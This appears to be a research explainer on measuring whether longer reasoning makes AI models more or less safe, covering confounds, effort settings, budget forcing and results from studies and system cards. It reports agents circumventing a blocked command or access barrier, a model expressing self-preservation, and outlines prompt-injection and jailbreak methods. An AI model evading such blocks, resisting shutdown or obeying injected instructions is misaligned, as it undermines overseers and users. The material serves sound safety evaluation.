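# Measuring how reasoning length affects the safety of AI models: confounds and experimental controls

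## What it means for reasoning length to affect safety

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Most language models will do some of this if a user asks them to go step by step. Developers train reasoning models to do it unprompted, mainly through reinforcement learning, which here rewards chains of steps that end in correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how the resulting models split a problem into parts, try more than one approach, check their results and go back when an approach fails. The intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought.

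Researchers usually measure the length of a reasoning trace in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model writes one at a time. OpenAI tells developers to expect a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response, depending on the problem. Its API provides the number of reasoning tokens but not their text, so outside researchers can count the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's commercial models but cannot read them. They can do both with open models such as DeepSeek-R1.

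More reasoning has made models better at mathematics and programming, but it could make them either more or less safe. A longer trace leaves more room to notice that a request is harmful, and also more room to arrive at a justification for complying. Published results are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on harmful requests that the model had to piece together from a long text. Raising the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons, improved the safety score at every text length. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reported the opposite pattern on a standard set of harmful requests. Three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model complied with fewer of these requests as the cap on their reasoning was lowered from 1,024 tokens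 to single digits, and with the fewest when reasoning was turned off. On a second set, made up of disguised requests, the cap made little difference until it was very low.

The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of changing reasoning length, so both may be right. Comparing them requires defining "safety" and what it would mean for length to affect it.

### What counts as safety

The most common test is whether a model refuses harmful requests. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) measures both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless prompts it wrongly refuses. Refusing more prompts lowers the first but tends to raise the second, so a model that refuses everything has a perfect attack success rate of zero even though it is useless.

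Reporting only attack success or only refusals of harmless requests can mislead. Ri and colleagues tested four open models with reasoning on and off, and reasoning improved none of them on both measures. It made three more compliant with harmful and harmless requests alike, and made GPT-OSS-20B more inclined to refuse. Attack success alone would suggest that reasoning is dangerous in three models and protective in the fourth, when it had mostly changed how readily each model complied with requests in general.

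Other studies look at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The safe response is to ignore these instructions, and the attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows them. Some studies measure honesty, meaning whether a model tells the user what it has grounds to believe, even when a false answer would serve a goal in the prompt. Others ask models how they regard being switched off. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more self-preservation in longer reasoning traces.

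There is no reason to expect reasoning length to affect all of these in the same direction. For example, extra reasoning might help a model both spot an injected instruction and construct a more plausible lie.

### Prompt, trace and outcome

A few letters make the rest easier to state. X is the prompt, and D is its difficulty. In mathematics, difficulty means roughly what it means for a student. In safety tests it is more often ambiguity: a plain request for bomb-making instructions is easy in this sense, and a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix is harder, because it could come from a worried parent or from a poisoner. Z is the trace. It has a length L, the number of tokens, and a content C, the steps and considerations in it. Y is the outcome, such as whether the final answer is unsafe. (Papers do not share a notation. In *Correlation or Causation* (2025), Z is the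 instruction and X the chain of thought.)

```
  effort setting -----+-------------------+
                      |                   |
                      v                   v
  prompt X ------> trace Z ---------> outcome Y
  difficulty D     length L               ^
      |            content C              |
      +-----------------------------------+
```

Each arrow stands for a possible influence. The prompt shapes the trace, which may shape the outcome. The prompt and the effort setting can also influence the outcome directly.

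The diagram has no arrow directly from the experimenter to L. In a drug trial, the researcher decides who gets 10 milligrams and who gets 20, and with proper randomisation nothing about the patient influences the choice. Reasoning length, by contrast, results from the model's response to X. The model writes one token at a time, and at each point the prompt and the text so far determine how likely it is to write the marker that ends the trace. L is the token count when that marker appears, so nobody knows its value until the content is complete.

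Providers' settings give experimenters only a little more control over reasoning length. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* documentation says that a Claude model may skip the trace on a simple question and reason at length on a hard one, and that the effort setting guides this but doesn't guarantee a number of tokens. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Stating a token budget in the prompt is no more reliable, since Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 struggled to keep to one. An experimenter can impose a length by budget forcing, either cutting the trace off at a limit or preventing it from ending and adding a word such as "Wait", but the model would not have written the resulting text by itself.

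Epidemiologists have a similar problem with weight loss. A trial can assign people to a diet or an exercise programme, but it can't assign them to have lost ten kilos. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* uses weight loss as an example of a vague treatment, because people lose weight through exercise and diet but also through depression, cancer and amputation. The effect of weight loss on health has no single value until someone specifies how the weight was lost. A trace can likewise grow because the model rechecked its answer, considered who might be asking, repeated the same reasoning, or used more words for the same thought.

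### How difficulty can imitate an effect of length

Suppose a safety test contains clear and ambiguous prompts. A model responds unsafely to 5% of the clear prompts and 30% of the ambiguous ones, regardless of the length of its reasoning trace, so length has no effect on safety. But the model tends to write longer traces when the prompt is ambiguous. Clear prompts account for 80 of 100 short traces but only 20 of 100 long ones.

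| | Clear prompts | Ambiguous prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short traces | 4 unsafe of 80 (5%) | 6 unsafe of 20 (30%) | 10 unsafe of 100 (10%) |
| Long traces | 1 unsafe of 20 (5%) | 24 unsafe of 80 (30%) | 25 unsafe of 100 (25%) |

Anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that long reasoning is two and a half times as dangerous as short reasoning. The figure for long traces is a weighted average:

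P(unsafe | long) = P(unsafe | clear) × P(clear | long) + P(unsafe | ambiguous) × P(ambiguous | long) = 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.25

The two groups' rates differ only because the groups contain different mixes of clear and ambiguous prompts. If both groups were half clear and half ambiguous, both rates would be 17.5%. Difficulty is a confounder here because it influences both length and safety, which makes them correlated without one causing the other.

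Confounding can also hide a benefit. If longer reasoning halved the unsafe rate on both kinds of prompt, to 2.5% and 15%, and everything else stayed the same, the long traces would have a pooled unsafe rate of 12.5%. That is still higher than the 10% for short traces, even though longer reasoning lowers the rate on both kinds of prompt. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The assumption that models write more on harder prompts is realistic. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on harder competition mathematics problems at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

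### Three questions about length

The question "Does longer reasoning make models less safe?" can mean at least three things, and a study that answers one may not answer the others.

An operator, meaning whoever runs the model in a product, will mostly want to know how raising the effort setting affects Y. In one respect this is the easiest of the three questions to answer, because an experimenter can assign the setting, unlike L. If the experimenter runs every prompt repeatedly at both low and high effort, any difference in Y beyond chance is an effect of the setting.

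A difference in safety between effort levels need not be an effect of reasoning length. Anthropic's system inserts the effort level into the prompt, so changing the level also changes the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Effort* page, the setting also affects tool calls and the text of the answer, not just the reasoning trace. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, measured the effects of effort on agents, which use tools to carry out tasks of many steps. In one set of programming tasks, the project's history happened to contain the official solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Models also generally checked their own work more at higher effort. If an agent broke more rules at high effort, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was longer deliberation or a strategy that it rarely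 uses at low effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* gives a similar warning about its result for GPT-oss-120b, since effort may alter "self-correction, response style, and safety-policy activation".

Changing the effort setting sometimes does not change reasoning length at all. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) reports running Claude Opus 5 on 18 forced-choice dilemmas, 40 times per dilemma at each effort level. The model produced visible reasoning in none of the 720 responses at low effort and none of the 720 at medium effort, so comparing those two levels would have revealed nothing about length. Higher effort made the model more likely to reason at all, but the sweep did not establish that it reasoned more deeply once it started. This kind of test, which establishes whether an intervention changed reasoning length as intended, is called a manipulation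 check.

A different question is whether longer responses to the same prompt are less safe. To test this, the experimenter runs a prompt many times without controlling length and compares the longer traces with the shorter ones. Length varies between runs because of randomness in the model's output. X is the same in every run, so D is too, and the weights in the pooled example cannot differ.

Researchers have used this within-question comparison mostly to study accuracy, where its results differ from those of comparisons across questions. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (Su, Healey and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten responses per question from two small models on two sets of mathematics problems. Across all questions in the harder set, wrong answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. But among responses to the same question, accuracy rose at first, peaked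 at the second or fourth shortest response, and then declined in three of the four pairings of model and problem set. In the remaining pairing, the shortest response was the most accurate.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, using 16 traces per question and ten models. They subtracted each question's averages before correlating length with correctness, and shorter traces were still associated with correct answers in most models. They also dropped every question that a model got right all 16 times or wrong all 16 times, because such a question cannot show whether length matters. Likewise, a prompt that a model always refuses contributes nothing to a safety comparison, so the evidence has to come from borderline prompts and may not apply to others. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found a similar pattern in accuracy, which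 varied with length mainly on questions that the model solved only some of the time.

Comparing long and short runs on the same question controls for difficulty, but it doesn't show whether length causes mistakes or mistakes make the run longer. Feng and colleagues took reasoning traces that had led to wrong answers and edited out the abandoned approaches, and accuracy rose substantially. This suggests that the abandoned approaches themselves caused errors, though the editing also shortened the traces, so length could also explain the gain.

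The last question is how length affects safety when content is held fixed. Ideally, an experimenter would compare two traces with the same steps and considerations, one 300 tokens long and the other 900. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) comes close by pairing concise and wordy responses in which a model follows the same plan. For models trained independently as reasoners, the extra tokens had almost no effect on accuracy. Even if the same proved true of safety, further reasoning could still be useful. If long traces are safer because they give the model room to notice a harmful purpose, the benefit comes from a change in content, and an experiment that holds content fixed removes that benefit.

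A single model could show three different relationships between reasoning length and safety. Raising the effort setting might lower the unsafe rate because the model compares requests with its rules more often. At any given setting, however, its longest responses to a prompt might be unsafe more often than the others because they are the ones in which it wavered. Padding a trace with extra words might change nothing, which would mean that length itself has no effect.

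Four problems make these questions hard to answer. First, difficulty can raise both the length of a trace and the chance of an unsafe answer, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. Second, forcing a trace to be shorter or longer makes it unnatural, so a change in safety may come from the disruption rather than the number of tokens. Third, a model's statements may not match its behaviour. It may write that it would rather not be switched off but do nothing to prevent it, or say it doesn't mind but resist. Fourth, the written reasoning may not be faithful to the computation behind the answer. Ri and colleagues strengthened this worry by predicting refusals with 76% to 88% balanced accuracy from four models' internal states at the first token of the trace.

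## OpenAI's o1 tests: the effort requested and the reasoning actually used

An operator can choose how much reasoning to request but not how much the model then writes. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, while requesting different amounts of reasoning. Attacks mostly succeeded less often when the researchers requested more reasoning. But among responses at the same requested level, those with the longest reasoning were usually more vulnerable than typical ones.

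The OpenAI researchers measured inference-time compute, the computation a model performs while answering, which grows with reasoning length. They requested more reasoning, as a developer might to get better answers to mathematics problems. They did not train the models to resist these attacks or, outside the image tests, prompt them to watch for attacks.

### Clear-cut rules and ambiguous policies

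The simplest tests used math problems. Each prompt told the model to ignore any text between two markers, then gave it an addition, a multiplication or a harder problem. The attacker could write only between the markers, and tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. Every problem has one correct answer, so it is clear whether an attack worked.

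The same is true of the browsing test, in which the model answered a factual question using a web page where the attacker had added instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Human evaluators agreed perfectly with the automated grader about which attacks had succeeded. Another test covered only unambiguous rules from OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave.

The attacks varied in strength. Some filled the prompt with examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted. Others used a second AI model to write an attack and revise it using feedback from each failure, up to 25 times. The most powerful attacks directly optimised the numbers that represent words inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt and calculated the attack success rate for different combinations of attack strength and compute.

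Requests for harmful information are harder to grade. When a prompt asked how people had got away with plagiarism, a model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation. The automated grader counted this as help with wrongdoing, but the researchers found nothing illegal in the response. Even human evaluators often disagreed about such cases.

If the policy allows an answer that the grader marks as unsafe, more reasoning may not lower the attack success rate, however well the model applies the policy. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, whose rulings under a vague law test the law as well as the judge. They wanted to test only whether extra reasoning helps the model apply rules, so they relied mainly on tasks with clear ones.

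On those tasks, the attack success rate usually fell towards zero as compute grew. Results on harmful requests were mixed, and the AI attacker succeeded within a few attempts however much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute its success to a mismatch between the grader and OpenAI's policies, because the attacker typically removed the harmful purpose from a request and left a question that the model was allowed to answer. This explanation is plausible, but it also explains away the result least favourable to extra reasoning. Judges who did not know the compute level could test it by regrading the successful attacks.

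The grading method can change results this much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an average success rate of 96.0% for attacks in less widely used languages under one scoring method and 2.7% under another. These attacks ranked as the most effective in the comparison under the first method and the least effective under the second.

Extra reasoning did help on one set of harmful requests. The researchers combined 60 requests with 35 known jailbreak techniques, and for each request they averaged the scores of the worst tenth of responses. This average improved almost steadily with compute. The techniques were fixed in advance, so they could not adapt to the model as the AI attacker did.

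### Where extra reasoning did not help

Attack success sometimes rose with compute before it fell. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very low compute, succeeded more often with somewhat more, and failed again as compute grew further. The researchers think the model reasoned too little at very low compute to carry out the attacker's instructions. An experiment with only two low settings would have suggested that reasoning makes models less safe.

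Extra reasoning also did much less against images that an attacker had subtly altered. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out that these images fooled a version of o1 with vision 46% of the time, and still did so 39% of the time at the highest compute shown. They propose that reasoning helps only if the model already understands the altered input well enough to follow instructions about it.

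To test this, McDonald and colleagues took an open reasoning model that can read images and trained its image-processing part to resist such alterations. More reasoning had given the original model little protection, but it gave the retrained model significantly more. For one picture of a weevil, the insect's characteristic snout came up 28 times in the retrained model's reasoning. It came up four times in the original model's reasoning, which concluded that the snout was absent and led to a wrong answer. The effect of reasoning length can therefore depend on what the model can perceive before it starts to reason.

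### Why the longest responses were more vulnerable

Models vary in how much they reason even at a fixed setting. Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of responses that used the most compute at each requested level with responses near the median. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the high-compute responses. Zaremba and colleagues call this failure "nerd sniping" and suggest that the model was stuck in unproductive loops.

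Requesting more reasoning could still help. Suppose weak attacks succeed 10% of the time at low effort and 5% at high effort, while strong attacks succeed 40% of the time at low effort and 20% at high effort. Suppose also that strong attacks make the model reason for longer, so they account for 20% of median-length responses and 80% of the longest ones.

| | Weak attacks | Strong attacks | Median-length responses | Longest responses |
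|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 10% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| High effort | 5% | 20% | 8% | 17% |

In this invented example, higher effort halves every success rate. Length has no effect of its own within an effort level, but at both levels attacks succeed about twice as often on the longest responses because more of those responses come from strong attacks.

The real pattern could have this cause, or the loops could do harm by distracting the model from its rules. Giving in to an attack may also make the trace longer. For example, a model that multiplies its answer by seven has to solve the problem and then do another calculation.

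Comparing requested levels shows what happens to safety when an operator raises the setting. Comparing responses within a level comes closer to showing whether longer responses to the same prompt are less safe, but it pools different prompts and attacks. Answering that question would require comparing responses to the same prompt. Neither comparison shows the effect of length when the content of the reasoning stays the same.

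An operator could still use both findings. Raising the setting may reduce successful attacks overall, and an abnormally long trace may be a useful warning sign even if its length did not cause the failure. An abnormally short trace can be a warning sign too. The researchers found a prompt that made models reason less, and adding it to an attack, which they call a "think less" attack, raised the success rate, more for o1-mini than for o1-preview. The requested level stayed fixed while reasoning length changed, but the higher success rate may not be due only to shorter reasoning, because the added text could also have made the attack more persuasive.

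### Forty testers who did not know the setting

In the study's best-controlled experiment, forty human testers tried to make o1-preview break OpenAI's policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. They tested the model at five requested levels of compute without knowing which level they faced. The researchers randomised the order of the levels and rotated testers between batches.

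The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, 100 in total. The researchers then tried each prompt at the four other levels, so they tested every level with 80 prompts that had succeeded at another level.

| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
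| Transferred prompts that succeeded | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Testers who knew they faced the highest level might have tried harder, or given up on subtle approaches because they expected to fail. Concealing the level guards against both. Random order stops practice or fatigue from favouring one level, and rotation stops the best testers from all working on the same one. With these controls, the gap between the lowest and highest levels is hard to attribute to the testers.

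The paper describes concealing the reasoning level from testers, but they may have guessed it from the wait, since more reasoning usually takes longer. The paper does not mention concealing the level from the people who reviewed the testers' successes. The experiment also had no harmless requests, so it cannot show whether the model refused more of everything at the highest level, which would also have made testers need more attempts.

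The averages are also imprecise, since each is based on only 20 successes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, the standard error would be about 2 attempts at level 1 and 5 at level 5. The doubling from 11.0 to 22.6 would then be just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the differences between levels 2, 3 and 4 would be too small.

The transfer results have a different weakness, because the levels did not receive the same prompts. Level 1 received prompts that had worked at levels 2 to 5, while level 5 received prompts that had worked at levels 1 to 4. If defeating a higher level takes a stronger prompt, level 1 received stronger prompts overall, and the decline from 36% to 19% overstates the benefit of reasoning. Researchers could check this by comparing the two levels on only the 60 prompts from levels 2, 3 and 4, which both received.

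Randomising the order of the compute levels supports the claim that requesting more compute made o1-preview harder to attack, but it doesn't show whether the extra tokens were responsible.

### Why a setting is not a dose

The five effort levels in the o1 experiment have no unit of measurement, so we can't tell how much more effort one level requests than another. Zaremba and colleagues say they requested more reasoning effort but don't explain how the request works inside the system. It could change the instructions the model receives, how readily the model ends its trace, or something else. Any of these changes might also affect how closely the model follows its rules or how cautiously it words its answer.

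A manipulation check can at least measure the change in reasoning length. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one on two open Qwen3 models. Verma prompted each model to keep its reasoning under a target number of tokens while solving school mathematics problems, then counted the tokens it used.

| Tokens requested | Tokens used by Qwen3-8B | Tokens used by Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
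| 256 | 433 | 397 |
| 512 | 667 | 479 |
| 1,024 | 735 | 565 |

Qwen3-8B exceeded the smallest budget by 69% on average and used 28% less than the largest. Quadrupling the requested budget made its reasoning only 1.7 times as long, and the larger model's only 1.4 times as long. Accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if both models were already reasoning about as much as the problems required.

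Verma tested models on mathematics with a token budget written into the prompt, so the results don't show how closely models follow a provider's effort setting. Verma left out GPT-oss-20b, an open model that does have effort settings, because the testing software could not count its reasoning tokens directly. The results do show why a study should report the tokens a model used, since a graph plotted against the requested budgets of 256, 512 and 1,024 would suggest a much wider range of reasoning lengths than either model produced.

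### Analysing by request or by tokens used

The same problem arises in clinical trials when some patients skip the drug. Researchers can compare everyone assigned to take the drug with everyone who wasn't, regardless of who actually took it. This intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of prescribing the drug. Researchers can also compare patients by how many pills they took, but people who take every pill may be healthier or more careful in other ways, and the comparison would then mix the effects of those traits with the effect of the drug.

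Requesting a level of effort is equivalent to prescribing the drug. If researchers run the same prompts at every level, comparing the results by requested level is a fair test of the request, even if the model's reasoning doesn't always match it. The vulnerable 5% came from sorting the responses by tokens used instead, which brings back the differences between prompts.

There is a way to estimate the effect of the tokens themselves while keeping the advantages of the first analysis. Let Y be the unsafe rate and L the average number of reasoning tokens, both calculated separately for a low and a high request:

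effect per token = (Y_high − Y_low) / (L_high − L_low)

Suppose Qwen3-8B had used the same numbers of tokens in a safety test, and its unsafe rate had fallen from 20% to 17% as the requested length rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens. The model used only 302 more tokens, so the better estimate of the reduction is about 1 percentage point per 100 tokens. Using the requested increase of 768 tokens would give about 0.4 percentage points per 100.

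Statisticians call this an instrumental variable estimate. It assumes that the request affects safety only by changing the number of tokens. If a higher setting also makes the model attend more closely to its instructions, the estimate wrongly includes that benefit in the effect of the tokens. The undisclosed workings of an effort setting therefore matter even when researchers can count every token.

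Several of the o1 graphs plot attack success against the compute a model used rather than the level requested, with gaps where too few responses used a given amount. Confounding could distort these graphs in either direction. The longest responses within a level were usually more vulnerable, so sorting by compute used may make extra reasoning look less helpful than it is.

The graphs for the AI attacker may have the opposite problem. They plot the model's compute over a series of attempts that ends at the first success. If that figure is a total, an attack that succeeds quickly will show little compute because the model gave few responses, whether or not reasoning protects the model. The experiment with human testers avoids this problem because it groups results by the level of effort requested.

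### Results for newer models

The o1 models are now old, and evidence from their successors is less clear. Developers publish many safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives several results at maximum reasoning effort. In one test, a second model blocked an agent's request to run a command. GPT-5.6 Sol then tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In another, the agent met a barrier such as an access error, and Sol tried to get past it in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra.

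These figures compare two models at one setting, so they show that Astra behaved better but not whether either model would have behaved differently with less reasoning. In the card's factual-error results, Astra also made fewer errors than Sol, and OpenAI reports that the improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings. A comparison at high effort alone would therefore make Astra's advantage look smaller.

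Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a more direct comparison. It reports how often prompt injections succeeded against two other Claude models with reasoning on and off. The attacks came from an automated tool built by the security company Gray Swan, and the rates below are for models without Anthropic's additional prompt-injection defences.

| Task and attacker | Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
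|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Coding, original attacker | Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Opus 5 | 90.93% | 84.94% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 40.30% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% | 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4.86% |

In four of the six comparisons, fewer attacks succeeded when reasoning was on. In coding, Opus 5 did better with reasoning and Sonnet 5 did slightly worse against the original attacker, but both effects reversed against the stronger one. The pattern from o1 therefore partly holds, at least for turning reasoning on. These tests did not compare low, medium and high effort, so they can't show whether reasoning for longer helps further.

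Anthropic's safety filters also complicate the Opus 5 results, because they can redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the original attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses to requests meant for Opus 5, so the Opus 5 comparison partly compares responses from Opus 4.8. No requests to Sonnet 5 were redirected in that test, which makes its small difference easier to interpret, although both of its rates were close to zero.

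Gray Swan also discovered that its earlier results for Claude 5 models had failed the most basic manipulation check. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used reasoning because Anthropic's API had begun to turn it on by default, so the old comparison had tested models that could reason in both conditions. Anthropic published corrected figures, but the same test is impossible for Claude Fable 5.1 because API users cannot turn its reasoning off.

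## SafeChain and budget forcing: reasoning cut short or extended by force

With an effort setting, the model still determines how long each trace is. Budget forcing controls the length directly by editing the trace as the model writes it. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) introduced the method to improve answers to mathematics problems, and *SAFECHAIN* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2025) applied it to harmful requests. The models in *SAFECHAIN* gave safer responses both when they did no reasoning and when they were forced to reason for longer than they otherwise would have.

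### How budget forcing works

Budget forcing controls the marker that ends a reasoning trace. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the marker at a token limit. It may also add "Final Answer:" so that the model answers with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen a trace, the software blocks the marker when the model tries to write it, and usually adds the word "Wait". The model then continues from text in which it appears to have hesitated. The software can repeat this until the trace reaches a minimum length.

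In one example, Muennighoff and colleagues asked their model how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". It counted two and would have stopped there, but the software added "Wait". The model then reread the question, counted again and found three.

The researchers made the model, s1-32B, by training a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Forced extension raised its accuracy from 50% to 57%, or from 15 correct answers to 17. The gains levelled off by the sixth extension, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

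Muennighoff and colleagues also blocked the marker twice per trace and varied the text they added. They tested this on the AIME problems, 500 other competition problems (MATH-500) and 198 doctoral-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Extension | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Marker blocked, no text added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
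| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

On the science questions, forcing two extensions lowered accuracy when the software added no text and raised it when the software added any of the three words. The gap is only nine questions, and the added words may also have changed how much more the model wrote.

### The SafeChain experiment

Jiang and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models and ran their length experiment on six of them. DeepSeek made these six by training Qwen and Llama models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters to imitate its larger model R1. The prompts were 310 requests from the StrongReject collection that plainly violate usage policies and 250 from WildJailbreak that disguise what they are asking for. Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, graded the responses. It had agreed with human graders on 88.2% of a sample of 272.

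Each model responded under four conditions:

- In the default condition, the model reasoned for as long as it chose.
- In ZeroThink, the software gave the model an empty trace, so it had to answer immediately.
- In LessThink, the software supplied a short trace: "Okay, the user ask for this, I can answer it without thinking much."
- In MoreThink, the software replaced the end marker, typically with "Wait", until it had done so ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens.

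The table gives the percentage of safe responses, with StrongReject first and WildJailbreak second.

| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 19.2 / 48.8 | 95.2 / 92.8 | 71.2 / 68.4 | 31.0 / 61.2 |
| R1-7B | 36.4 / 49.6 | 99.7 / 89.2 | 94.2 / 64.0 | 42.2 / 52.0 |
| R1-8B | 46.6 / 48.8 | 99.7 / 96.8 | 98.1 / 70.8 | 61.3 / 52.0 |
| R1-14B | 42.8 / 54.8 | 99.7 / 97.6 | 99.4 / 81.2 | 73.2 / 57.6 |
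| R1-32B | 50.5 / 57.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 92.4 | 76.4 / 58.8 |
| R1-70B | 55.3 / 67.2 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 99.7 / 94.8 | 86.9 / 73.6 |

All three interventions made every model safer on both tests, and ZeroThink had by far the largest effect. MoreThink raised the safe rate by an average of 20 points on StrongReject but only 5 on WildJailbreak, where four of the six models gained eight prompts or fewer out of 250. The researchers also sampled five responses per prompt on smaller sets, where some of the stricter measures did not improve. For R1-14B, the share of WildJailbreak prompts with five safe responses out of five fell from 42% to 40%, a difference of one prompt.

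### Why length alone does not explain the results

If safety simply rose or fell with reasoning length, either ZeroThink or MoreThink should have made the models less safe, but neither did. Length could still explain the results if safety is lowest at intermediate lengths, but then all six models would have to naturally reason at close to their own least safe length. It is more likely that the interventions changed something besides length.

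The inserted words are an obvious possible confound. ZeroThink and LessThink differ by one 13-word sentence. R1-7B gave safe responses to 89.2% of WildJailbreak prompts with ZeroThink's empty trace, 64.0% with LessThink's sentence, and 49.6% with a full trace. The sentence alone therefore accounts for 25 of the 40 points between no reasoning and normal reasoning. It includes "I can answer it", which may commit the model to complying. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, for some prompts, opening sentences with similar meanings led to entirely different refusal outcomes in models of this kind, which is another reason to suspect the wording.

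"Wait" could have the opposite effect. It implies that something is wrong with the text so far, so a model that has just planned a harmful answer may reconsider that plan. Jiang and colleagues suggest that MoreThink helps because a long trace lets the model reflect on its earlier reasoning. That may be true, but MoreThink also prompts the model to reflect by inserting "Wait" up to ten times. An extension phrase such as "Now for the details" might have produced equally long traces but less safe responses.

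Part of ZeroThink's benefit comes from how the responses were graded. Jiang and colleagues graded the trace and the answer together, so a response could fail because of its trace alone. ZeroThink empties the trace, which removes that cause of failure. When they graded the two parts separately, 22.4% of StrongReject responses had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, and 41.1% were safe in both parts. Ignoring the traces would therefore have raised the safe rate from 41.1% to 63.5%. ZeroThink raised it to at least 95% for every model, so it must also have changed many of the answers.

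It may have done so by making the models refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. These tests cannot rule that out because they contain only harmful requests. The researchers also checked Llama-Guard against human graders only on responses that models wrote without interference, so its accuracy on traces full of forced restarts is uncertain.

In the same study, unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones when there was no intervention, the opposite of the pattern under forced length. A refusal takes a few sentences and a set of harmful instructions takes many, so the decision to comply can make a response longer even if long reasoning is not dangerous. MoreThink removes that explanation by imposing the length from outside, but the resulting trace is unnatural.

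### How forced traces differ from natural ones

A trace that ends at a token limit may stop in the middle of an argument. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, asked a model to simplify the square root of 242. With 256 tokens of reasoning, it correctly answered 11√2. With 2,048, it reached the limit while needlessly factorising 242 again, just after writing "242 = 2 *", and answered 2. Such interruptions can be common. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, divided a small model's reasoning into steps of 256 tokens. After training on long traces, the model left 75% of steps incomplete when it had one step and 85% when it had sixteen, compared with 1.4% when it could write freely.

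Guiding a model to finish its reasoning early does much less damage than cutting the reasoning off. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, built a small predictor that estimates how much reasoning would follow each possible next token. At the start of each paragraph, their method uses these estimates to favour tokens that lead to an earlier finish. They compared this method with cutting traces off, using R1-32B on the AIME problems.

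| Condition | Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Natural length | 7,694 | 72.6% |
| Cut off at a limit | 2,936 | 40.0% |
| Steered towards brevity | 2,873 | 56.7% |

The shortened traces had almost the same average length, but steering gave five more correct answers out of 30 than cutting traces off. An experimenter who only cut traces off would attribute the whole 33-point loss to shorter reasoning, when about half of it came from how the reasoning ended.

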